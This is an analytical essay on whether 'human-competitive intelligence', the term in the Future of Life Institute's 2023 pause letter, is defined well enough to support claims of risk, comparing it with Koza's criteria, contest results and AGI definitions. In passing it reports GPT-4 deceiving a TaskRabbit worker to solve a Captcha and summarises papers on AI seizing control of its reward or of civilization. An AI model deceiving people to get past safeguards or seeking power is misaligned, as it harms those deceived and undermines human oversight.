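# Whether "human-competitive intelligence" is defined well enough to support claims of profound risk to society

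## The 2023 claim and what "well defined enough" means

"Human-competitive intelligence" loosely means the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to perform about as well as people do. The phrase reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. The institute asked AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest language model (a program that generates text). By early May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

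The letter opens with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". Its second paragraph begins, "Contemporary AI systems are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". The institute doesn't define "human-competitive" anywhere in the letter. The plainest reading is that a system is human-competitive when it performs as well as people by some stated standard, but the institute doesn't give one.

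Four questions follow the claim about general tasks. Should people let machines flood information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk losing control of their civilization?

The term "human-competitive" introduces all four outcomes, but they would take quite different machines. A flood of propaganda needs cheap, passable text, which a program well below the level of a professional writer could supply. To automate every job, employers would need machines as good as their workers, or cheap enough that they would accept worse work. Machines that outsmart people are by definition better than people, so "competitive" understates their ability. Loss of control might need any of these machines or none,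 depending on how it happened.

### The argument in steps

The letter is a piece of advocacy and its reasoning runs through several paragraphs. Put in order, with the conclusion that readers have to draw for themselves added as step 3, it comes to this:

1. AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity. (The phrase describes whole systems and qualifies "intelligence".)
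2. Contemporary AI systems are becoming human-competitive at general tasks. (The adjective returns, but for performance at tasks.)
3. So contemporary systems, or their near successors, can pose profound risks. (The phrase has done its work and drops out.)
4. Developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is good reason to think that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. (The word is now "powerful".)
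5. Nobody has good reason to think so at present, because the laboratories are racing to build systems that even their makers cannot understand, predict or reliably control. (No comparison with people.)
6. So all laboratories should pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. (The comparison is with another machine.)

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 only with the added assumption that a system which is human-competitive at general tasks has human-competitive intelligence, and somebody could reasonably deny that. A pocket calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic, but nobody considers it intelligent. The word "general" is presumably there to exclude the calculator, but the institute does not list the general tasks or say how many would be enough.

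"Can pose" is weak wording, and it leaves step 1 open to two readings. If step 1 means only that widely used software can do serious harm, and that human-competitive systems are among the software that can, then it is probably true, but the phrase "human-competitive" adds nothing to it. If it means that the danger comes from the systems being human-competitive, the phrase matters a great deal and needs some definite meaning.

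Steps 4 to 6 don't use the term "human-competitive", so anyone who reached step 3 in another way, such as from a record of actual misuse, could keep the rest of the argument unchanged. If the term is badly defined, that damages steps 1 to 3 and leaves steps 4 to 6 in need of other support.

### What the institute added afterwards

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), a page of answers to critics dated 31 March, contains three statements that bear on the missing definition. It says current systems are "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks", whereas the letter described them only as "becoming" human-competitive. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stronger kind of system that many laboratories aim to build, as "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". It tells readers who think AGI is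 hype that "Regardless how we name it", AI systems are growing ever more powerful and nobody knows their upper bound.

The description of AGI comes closest to a definition. It specifies a range of tasks and a reference group, meaning the people the system is compared with. But it applies to future systems. The institute specifies no reference group for the systems of 2023, which are the subject of step 2, and a program that matches an average adult at writing a business letter is very different from one that matches the best living writers.

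The institute more or less gives up the term with the phrase "Regardless how we name it" and turns to incidents. In 2022 researchers showed that a model meant for designing medicines could generate novel biochemical weapons. OpenAI's own documentation described how GPT-4, suitably prompted, tricked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, a puzzle websites use to block programs. A news report described a suicide after a "conversation" with a chatbot. These incidents are better grounds for worry than the term "human-competitive", but they support a different argument. The drug-design model did one thing, and nobody would call it human-competitive at general tasks. The institute also grants that AI systems "of any capacity" cause harms such as discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power. That concession supports step 3 directly and makes step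 1 look less necessary.

It is also unclear whose meaning of "human-competitive" the FAQ records, and nobody can now recover what the letter's 27,565 signatories took the term to mean. Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other organisations. The remaining signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign, and the institute warns that its FAQ answers do not necessarily reflect their views.

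### The twelve works in the footnote

The institute supports step 1 with the words "as shown by extensive research" and a footnote listing twelve works. These works give different accounts of what makes AI dangerous, so a reader cannot get a single definition from them.

Four of them centre on a comparison with people. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, begins *Life 3.0* with AI that has overtaken human intelligence and spread through society. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) traces the risk to systems that perform at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks and have learned goals that conflict with human interests. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith,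 2021), the dangerous systems outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that grant power, and they also plan and understand what power would do for them.

Three more works trace the problem to objectives. Russell, in *Human Compatible*, blames machines built to pursue fixed goals that leave out much of what people care about. Brian Christian, in *The Alignment Problem*, blames a mismatch between what machine-learning systems come to pursue and what people value. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, blame the use of rewards to tell an agent its goal, which gives the agent reason to seize control of the reward. The agent's level of ability matters in this last case, but it isn't measured against human ability. Cohen and Hutter, writing for the technology site The Decoder, describe a "sufficiently advanced" agent.

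Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, attribute risk to the growing strength of AI systems because it at least amplifies existing dangers such as weapons and disinformation. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimate how much language models could reduce the time people need for work tasks, but their measure does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

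The risks described in the remaining works do not depend on a comparison with human ability. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) point to the size of language models, the uncurated web text used to train them and readers' readiness to treat fluent output as meaningful. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) describe harms from the ordinary operation of language models, such as leaking private data or giving bad medical advice, and expressly exclude risks that depend on superintelligence or on abilities several years away. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) point to existing AI's effects on information security and on the balance of power between states, companies and citizens.

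The footnote is therefore decent evidence that serious people see several kinds of serious risk in AI. It is poor evidence for the stronger reading of step 1, that being human-competitive is what makes a system dangerous. Even the four works that compare machines with people use different comparisons. Carlsmith's, with the "best humans" at some tasks, is much narrower than Bostrom's, which covers virtually all domains.

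"Shown" is also stronger than what several of these researchers claim. Ngo and colleagues call their work a position paper and say they hypothesize. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also offer a hypothesis. Hendrycks and Mazeika label their list of hazards "speculative".

### The reply from researchers whom the letter cited

On 31 March 2023, the four researchers who wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* answered the letter in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, which they had proposed themselves. But they put "human-competitive intelligence" in quotation marks, alongside "powerful digital minds", and treated it as an attribute of something imagined. The Future of Life Institute had cited them for a claim about a kind of system that, in their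 view, did not exist.

They object that the description is false and that such language is itself harmful. They argue that exaggerating what automated systems can do, and treating them as people, leads readers to suppose that a sentient being is behind the text. These readers then trust the output of programs like ChatGPT uncritically and hold the programs responsible for it, when accountability lies with the companies that build them.

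The part about trust has some support from Weidinger and colleagues, cited in the same footnote, who warn that presenting a conversational program as "human-like" may lead users to overestimate it and use it unsafely. But neither their paper nor the DAIR statement measures how a phrase in an open letter affects its readers. The charge also fits "digital minds", which suggests somebody inside the machine, better than it fits "human-competitive at general tasks", which can be read as a claim only about results. Still, the word "intelligence" in the letter's opening sentence leads the reader to think of minds again.

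Asked whether its letter fuels hype, the Future of Life Institute answers that the abilities of current systems are real and important, that many leading scientists think AGI is achievable, and that no natural law prevents it. It adds that it may be wrong, but that the implications are profound if it is right. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks the institute exaggerates, but it leaves most of the DAIR complaint unanswered, since inflated language could mislead people today even if AGI arrived when expected.

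The two sides also disagree about which risks deserve attention. According to DAIR, the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms from AI, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. This is somewhat overstated, since the letter includes a question about propaganda and calls for liability and watermarking. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay directed mainly at a *Nature* editorial that dismissed long-term AI risks, contains the obvious reply that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that regulation has to deal with both anyway. But caring about both does not settle what "human-competitive" means, and DAIR's criticism on that point holds whether or not one shares its priorities.

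### Four ways for a term to be defective

People who complain that a term is "not well defined" may have any of several faults in mind, and the remedies differ.

A term is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "The committee meets biweekly" could mean twice a week or every two weeks. Both meanings are exact, and the listener only needs to know which one the speaker intended. A term is vague when it has no sharp boundary. A house two minutes from the station is clearly "near the station" and one two hours away is not, but there is no exact distance at which a house stops being near. A term is incomplete when it calls for a comparison and the speaker leaves out half of it, as when a washing powder is sold as "30 per cent more effective" without saying than what. A term is unmeasurable when its meaning is clear enough but nobody has a way to find out whether it applies. For example, the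 number of people in Paris who were humming at noon yesterday is an exact quantity, but nobody has a way to count them.

"Human-competitive" plainly has the first three faults. It is ambiguous because it could mean doing a task as well as people do, being able to take work from people (which a worse but much cheaper system might manage), or having a mind equal to theirs. It is vague about how close to human performance a system has to come, and "general tasks" is vague about how many tasks count. It is incomplete because the letter doesn't specify a reference group, or whether the people in the comparison have tools, colleagues or a deadline.

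Whether "human-competitive intelligence" is also unmeasurable depends on how one fills its other gaps. The claim "at least as accurate as the median practising radiologist at finding fractures in a given set of X-rays" specifies a sense, a group and a boundary, and a hospital could test it in a week. "At least as intelligent as the median adult" also specifies a group and a boundary but leaves open what to test, so specifying those two is not enough to make the comparison measurable.

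### Warnings, forecasts and rules

How much this matters depends on what the speaker is using the term to do. A warning that the ice is thin is useful without a measured thickness, because skaters know roughly what thin ice is and what to do about it. A warning can leave borderline cases unsettled as long as the clear cases are clear and it identifies the right danger. The danger doesn't have to be likely either. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat the field's standard reasoning that a very small chance of an extremely large loss is enough to make prevention worthwhile. Ambiguity damages a warning more than vagueness does, because it can lead people to guard against different things. Someone who takes "competitive" to mean a threat to wages would ask for different precautions than someone who takes it to mean a threat to human control.

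A forecast also needs a reference group, a set of tasks, a date and a way of measuring, so that someone can later tell whether it came true. Without them, two people can look at the same system in the same year and each claim to have been right. Carlsmith puts probabilities on his premises but cautions that the claims in question are "imprecisely operationalized".

Developers must be able to tell in advance whether a legal rule covers them, and some will have money at stake. Speed limits are numbers for this reason. A car does not suddenly become dangerous between 50 and 51 kilometres an hour, but drivers and police can both measure its speed. Law also uses vague standards, which work only once a court or regulator has the authority to decide what they require. One example is the letter's demand that AI systems be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites the OECD AI Principles,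 under which systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk".

In the part of its letter that would have to work as a rule, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" and did not use the term "human-competitive". When critics objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant either, the institute proposed a threshold based on the total computation used in a training run. A laboratory can count computation, so it would know whether it had crossed the threshold, whether or not computation tracks the danger.

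The steps of the letter's argument therefore do not all need the same precision. Step 1 is a warning, so a rough term is enough if its readers have the same danger in mind. Step 6 proposes a rule and uses a different term. Step 2 needs a more precise definition because it makes a testable factual claim about systems that already existed in 2023. Testing that claim requires knowing which people the systems are compared with, at which tasks, and under what conditions, and the institute did not specify these.

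## "Human-competitive" as a description of results

Long before the open letter, "human-competitive" had an exact technical meaning. John Koza of Stanford University used it to describe what was produced by genetic programming, a way of breeding computer programs by simulated evolution. A researcher starts with a population of randomly generated programs and a fitness measure, which is a rule for scoring how well each program does a task. The computer scores the programs, recombines the better ones, makes occasional random changes, and repeats the process with the offspring for many generations.

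The method needed a test of success. Arthur Samuel, an early researcher on machine learning, had suggested in 1983 that machines should do things that people would put down to intelligence if a human did them. That leaves the verdict to whoever is watching. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, leaves much of it to patent offices, journals and contest organisers instead. A result from an automated method is human-competitive if it meets at least one of eight criteria:

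- A. Somebody has patented it in the past, or it improves on a patented invention, or it would earn a patent as a new invention today.
- B. It is at least as good as a finding that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new science.
- C. It at least equals an entry in an archive that a panel of internationally recognised experts keeps.
- D. Scientists could publish it as a new finding on its merits, whether or not a machine produced it.
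- E. It at least equals people's latest answer to an old problem that they have been solving better and better over the years.
- F. It at least equals something that specialists regarded as an achievement when somebody first discovered it.
- G. It solves a problem that everyone in the field agrees is hard.
- H. It wins, or holds its own in, a regulated contest against people or against programs that people wrote.

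Some of these criteria are more exact than others. A patent examiner can decide whether a result meets A, and the score shows whether it won under H, but G depends on specialists' opinion, and "holds its own" in H has no stated lower limit. Still, for most results, some institution can decide whether they qualify or already has, while nobody has the authority to decide what counts as "human-competitive intelligence" in the letter.

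### Three of the 76 results

By 2010 Koza knew of 76 results from genetic programming that met the definition, in fields from quantum computing to telescope eyepiece design. Of the 31 that involved patents, 29 infringed an existing patent or did the same work as the patented invention, and two were new inventions.

One of the 29 is a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low-frequency signals through and blocks high ones. Each program in the population gave step-by-step instructions for building a circuit from a very simple starting circuit. The best program in the first generation produced a circuit with a single capacitor, which filtered the signal slightly. The best program of the whole run produced a ladder with seven rungs, each made of a capacitor and an inductor. George Campbell had patented this design in 1917, so the result met criterion A. The comparison was therefore with an engineer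 of 1917. When Koza and his colleagues published the result in 1996, the design was 79 years old and any engineer could have looked it up.

The software worked from a list of standard components, some ways of connecting them, and a score, without looking up the design. Koza also describes twelve later runs aimed at patented circuits and lens systems. Only two of the evolved designs infringed the patents, and the other ten met the same specifications in a different way. This is decent evidence that the method searches for designs rather than merely reproducing what its users already know.

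In 1997 the same group evolved a sorting network for seven items. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps that sorts items from any starting order. Each step compares the items in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. This network needed only 16 steps, and Koza lists it beside a 1962 patent by Daniel O'Connor and Raymond Nelson. Anyone can check it completely, because a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts everything, and there are only 128 such sequences of length seven. The result is exact but has very little bearing on society.

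The weakest of the three is a football program that David Andre and Astro Teller entered in the 1998 RoboCup, a tournament for football-playing machines. About half of the 34 human-written programs in the field did better, but a mid-field finish counts as holding its own. The comparison is with programmers' skill at writing football software, so the result does not measure how well anybody plays football.

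### The Humies

Since 2004 an annual conference on evolutionary computing has given cash prizes, the Humies, for human-competitive results published in the previous year. According to the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004* page, entries may use any evolutionary method, and until 2026 they had to meet one of Koza's eight criteria. Now there are four criteria, and a result must meet one of them. It must be patentable today as a new invention, have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as new science, beat the latest human solution to a hard problem that is long-standing or unsolved, or win a regulated contest.

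The shorter list is stricter in almost every respect. A rediscovered patent no longer counts, so the Campbell filter would not qualify on the ground for which Koza included it. A football program that finished mid-field would not qualify either. "Publishable" has become "published", and difficulty alone is no longer enough. The 2026 winners are still narrow. The gold award went to software that discovers better ways of computing mathematical functions, and the silver went to a study that used fossils of single-celled organisms to examine how sea life changed during the Eocene and Oligocene.

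### What the definition leaves out

A result needs to meet only one of eight criteria to count as human-competitive, so two such results may have no criteria in common. In *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners*, Kannappan, Spector and colleagues (2014) counted which criteria the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013 had met. Twenty-nine were publishable as new science, 26 solved a problem of agreed difficulty, ten met the patent criterion and only nine met the contest criterion. (Two of the researchers had won eight Humies between them, so they aren't neutral about the awards, but the counts are simple.) Although the typical winner met three or four criteria, the label "human-competitive" doesn't indicate which ones, and most winners involved no contest with people.

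The definition also covers outputs, without describing the system that produced them. Koza (2008), in *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming*, writes that the method "now routinely delivers human-competitive machine intelligence" for problems of automated design. The noun has changed from "result" to "intelligence", much as it does between steps 2 and 1 of the letter's argument. Koza at least limits the claim to design, and the range of fields among his 76 results gives it some support. But that range belongs to the method rather than to any single run. A run that has evolved a filter cannot go on to design a lens. Somebody has to supply new building blocks, a new fitness measure and usually a new simulator, and evolution starts again from a random population.

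The verdict also doesn't depend on how much of the work people did. Koza stresses how little expertise his group had to supply. For lenses, they used the format optical designers ordinarily use to describe a lens system, and no knowledge of the laws of optics. That is a fair point about expertise, but people still chose the problem and specified what would count as a good answer. Koza expects the method to do best where the objective is clear and good simulators exist.

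The definition of "human-competitive" also leaves out cost, which an employer would want to know before deciding whether a machine competes with an engineer. The two new inventions came from a run of almost 29 days on a machine with 1,000 processors. The computer Koza's group used between 1987 and 1994 produced no human-competitive results, while the one it used between 2000 and 2002, about 13,900 times as fast, produced twelve. He cautions that such comparisons of computing time are rough, but more computing clearly went with more and better results.

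### The 2025 programming final

The definition is not limited to evolved programs, so it can also be applied to language models. At the 2025 world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), held in Baku on 4 September, teams from 139 universities had five hours to solve twelve problems. Only perfect solutions earned points, time counted, and the top four teams won gold medals. Each team had three students sharing one computer, according to Arizona State University's report on its own team.

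Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that an advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of the twelve problems, including one that no university team solved. It worked remotely under the organisers' guidance and would have come second. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). OpenAI says its system had the same problem sheet, time limit and official judge as the students, and would have come first had it been a human team.

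Both results comfortably meet Koza's contest criterion if a system can hold its own in a contest without being officially ranked. The stricter 2026 list requires a win, so Google's result fails, and OpenAI's passes only if "would have come first" counts as winning.

Lin and Cheng note that the ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but did not review the system, processes or model. This applies Koza's definition in practice, since the judges looked only at the output. Several Gemini agents had each proposed solutions, run code and used all the attempts to improve their answers. Lin and Cheng don't say how many agents there were or what they cost to run, and the contest criterion doesn't require this information.

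Later contests make a win easier to establish. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, an OpenAI system scored 8,300 points in the algorithm division against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The match was an exhibition at an event OpenAI sponsored, but the opponents were among the best competitive programmers in the world. But the standard depends on who enters. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad must be under 20, so the perfect scores that two Chinese companies announced in 2026 put their models level with the seven best teenage contestants. The companies also received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), although the organisers graded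 the answers.

A system can also win by specialising. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describes one built for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems under the contestants' time, internet and submission limits, while the best human scored 498.27. The result can depend heavily on the set-up. On the 2025 problems, a smaller model from the same project scored 291 after training, well below the gold threshold of 438.3, but 468 when a surrounding procedure let it generate many solutions, evaluate them and refine them. A judge who saw only the submitted solutions would rate the same model as gold in one set-up and not in the other.

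### From results to danger

None of the twelve works in the letter's footnote is by Koza, so the Future of Life Institute probably didn't have his definition in mind. With his definition, step 1 of its argument would be the exact claim that systems can pose profound risks to society if they can produce something patentable, publishable or good enough for a contest. But about 25 of Koza's 76 results date from the 1990s, and a filter, a sorting network and a mid-table football program are no reason to fear for civilization.

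Meeting the definition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a result to pose a serious risk. Some results that meet it are dangerous. The drug-design model that generated novel biochemical weapons may well have produced patentable or publishable molecules, but they are dangerous because of what they do to the body, and would be just as dangerous if any competent chemist could have designed better ones. Large amounts of cheap propaganda can also pose a serious risk, even if none of the texts meets any of the eight criteria.

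Koza predicted that human-competitive results would become more frequent as computers became faster. Such a trend is some evidence that machines are becoming more capable. But anyone who treats the trend as a warning of risk, even if no single result is one, still has to say which capability is growing and what harm it could do.

### Result, task, job and system

Koza applied the adjective to results. Other people apply it to tasks, jobs and whole systems, and each of these needs different evidence.

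A result is a single output, such as one circuit or one proof. A single success is enough, however many runs failed before it.

A task is a recurring kind of problem. To be human-competitive at a task, a system has to match a stated group of people on new examples, at a stated success rate and under stated conditions. Solving ten of twelve new contest problems is much better evidence of this than one filter. But the task here is solving contest problems, which are fully specified and have an official judge to check the answers.

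A job involves doing tasks, but also deciding which tasks need doing, agreeing on that with other people, and answering for the outcome. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) rightly distinguishes performing a task from doing a job. It concluded after AtCoder that people had probably had their last realistic chance of winning such a contest against the best AI, but that human programmers "aren't obsolete". Both can be true, because programmers spend much of their time finding out what the program is supposed to do.

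A machine could win a Humie every year and still be unable to do anyone's job. Another could take over bookkeeping without producing a single human-competitive result in Koza's sense, because a bookkeeper can do the job well for forty years without producing anything patentable or publishable, or entering a contest.

A claim that a whole system is human-competitive covers everything the system can do, so it needs a list of tasks and a group of people to compare the system with. Definitions of AGI try to supply these in various ways. A win at the ICPC is evidence about one task on such a list.

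## Definitions of human-level and general AI

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, call a system "human-like" if its processes are comparable to ours and "human-level" if its performance is, and they point out that neither implies the other. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played chess at human level but was not human-like, since it searched through millions of positions a second, which no human player does. A faithful simulation of a four-year-old's mind would be human-like but would do worse than an adult at almost anything.

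*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud. His definition combined resemblance to the brain with usefulness. It covered systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. But a machine could meet either criterion without the other. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term among computer scientists from 2001, used it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and did not mention the brain.

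Most later definitions also consider only what a system can do. Morris and colleagues adopt this as a principle, so a system can qualify without being conscious or understanding things as people do. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that such a definition gives engineers no guidance about what to build. That is true, but the definition can still establish whether a system qualifies. Their stronger objection is that a test of what a system can do now measures its capacity and its past exposure together. An intelligent adult may fail a test on a subject she has never studied, and passing is weak evidence of a program's intelligence if it has already read the answers.

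For a claim about risk to society, what a system can do matters more than how it does it. A program that writes convincing fraudulent letters does the same damage however it produces them. Its inner workings become relevant for predicting how it will perform on untested tasks.

Some definitions of general intelligence don't compare machines with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) quotes a 2007 book that defines AGI as a system with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones. Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. These definitions don't require choosing a reference group, but using them to show that a machine is human-competitive requires measuring people on the same scale.

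### What a human-level definition has to fix

"As good as a human" is an incomplete comparison. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds three choices that such phrases leave unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A complete comparison also has to specify how many of those tasks the system must manage.

The choice of comparison group matters most for skills that few people have. The median adult cannot remove an appendix, so a robot that succeeded one time in ten would be far better than the median adult but dangerously worse than the median surgeon. Companies' definitions seldom specify the group. Fletcher and Khan (2026) note in *Pathways to AGI* that the definitions used by Microsoft, OpenAI and Google could all refer to the best human at each task, a random human or an average one. A definition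 collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) does specify the group, requiring a machine to be better than "the smartest humans" at all human cognitive skills.

The same three companies' definitions also cover different tasks. Fletcher and Khan quote Microsoft's definition as referring to "all tasks", Google's to "most cognitive tasks" and OpenAI's to "most economically valuable work". A machine that can't do manual work such as plumbing might meet Google's definition, but it couldn't meet Microsoft's if "all tasks" includes manual ones.

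"Most" and "all" set different thresholds. A system that can do 51 out of 100 tasks can do most of them, but even one that can do 99 cannot do all of them. The result also depends on whether one counts tasks or jobs. Suppose that a system can do 95 per cent of all tasks, that every job consists of 20 tasks, and that the system's failures are scattered at random. The chance that it can do everything in a given job is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so it can do nearly all tasks but not most jobs. The two counts are guaranteed to agree only if the system can do every task.

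The conditions for comparing AI with people include tools, time and cost. In an example from Morris and colleagues, comparing a self-driving car with someone who drives without modern safety aids would be of little use, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them.

### Five definitions side by side

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition specifies the kind of task and requires autonomy, but it does not specify which humans, and "most" could refer to kinds of job, hours worked or wages. A system that could do everything in law and finance but no cleaning or care work would be much closer to meeting the definition if work were measured by wages rather than hours. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that it does not, because OpenAI closed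 its robotics division in 2021.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a definition that specifies weights more exactly. Fletcher and Khan describe his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer decides to hire it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once AI could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. OpenAI has used more than one definition. On a page headed *Our vision for the future of AGI*, it describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without specifying any tasks or share of tasks. OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, a standard that involves no comparison with people.

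Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a grid. The columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The rows give levels of performance:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
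- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, such as adults literate and fluent in English for writing English, or surgeons for surgery. "Competent AGI" is therefore a demanding standard, because it requires being at least as good as the median practitioner at most cognitive tasks. No person comes close to meeting it, since no one is as good as the average surgeon at diagnosis, the average translator at Hungarian and the average lawyer at tax law.

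Morris and colleagues think the "Competent" level best matches what most people have meant by AGI. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals one level lower, as "Emerging AGI". They place the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at "Emerging", Legg's definition at "Competent", and OpenAI's at "Exceptional". By their reading, people use "AGI" for anything from slightly better than an unskilled person to better than 99 per cent of specialists.

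The grid also has gaps, which Morris and colleagues list. They don't specify the set of tasks, whether any are compulsory, or whether people and machines may use tools. They require a system to reach a given level at "most" tasks, but elsewhere expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100 per cent. A system that reached that level at 60 per cent of the tasks would pass under the first statement but fail under the second.

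Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), as summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), also criticise *Levels of AGI* for treating generality as all or nothing, and propose five levels of generality instead. The criticism is reasonable, because a system's breadth can vary as continuously as its performance. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody with finite resources could build the kind of broad, high-performing system that *Levels of AGI* describes. That is harder to accept, since the *Levels of AGI* grid requires a human standard on most tasks, not every conceivable task.

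AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers about two milestones in a series of forecasting surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey from autumn 2023. The first milestone, high-level machine intelligence, is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labour, is reached when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, respondents had to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

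The newest of the five, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as an AI at least equal to a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its abilities and its level in them. Its 33 authors include Max Tegmark, president of the institute that published the open letter, and Yoshua Bengio, who signed it. The definition shows what some of the same people would now accept as a precise statement, though it can't be used to establish what the 2023 letter meant.

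| Definition | People | Tasks | Share required | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI's Charter) | "Humans", no group given | Economically valuable work | Most, with no way of counting | High autonomy; nothing on time or cost |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The median adult who has the skill | Non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Most, with no figure | Capability, not deployment; use of tools left open |
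| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | "Human workers", no group given | Tasks of every kind, except where being human is an advantage | All | Unaided; better and cheaper; feasible, even if nobody adopts it |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | "Human workers", no group given | Occupations, with the same exception | All | The same |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | All | Some tests of speed; nothing on cost |

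Morris and colleagues are the only ones to give a percentile. Only the survey definitions mention cost, which makes them stricter than a requirement of human-level ability alone. A machine that did everything better than people but cost twice as much would exceed human level without being high-level machine intelligence.

### The ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists derived the theory from more than a century of human test scores using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with a few broad ones above many narrow ones. Publishers of the major clinical intelligence tests have built on it, explicitly or otherwise, since around 2000.

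For AI, the researchers use ten broad abilities and give each of them 10 per cent of the total. They divide each 10 per cent among narrower abilities and describe tasks for testing them. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100 per cent, and only then counts as AGI. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) were as follows:

| Ability (10 points each) | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
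|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list held in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing known facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
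| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |
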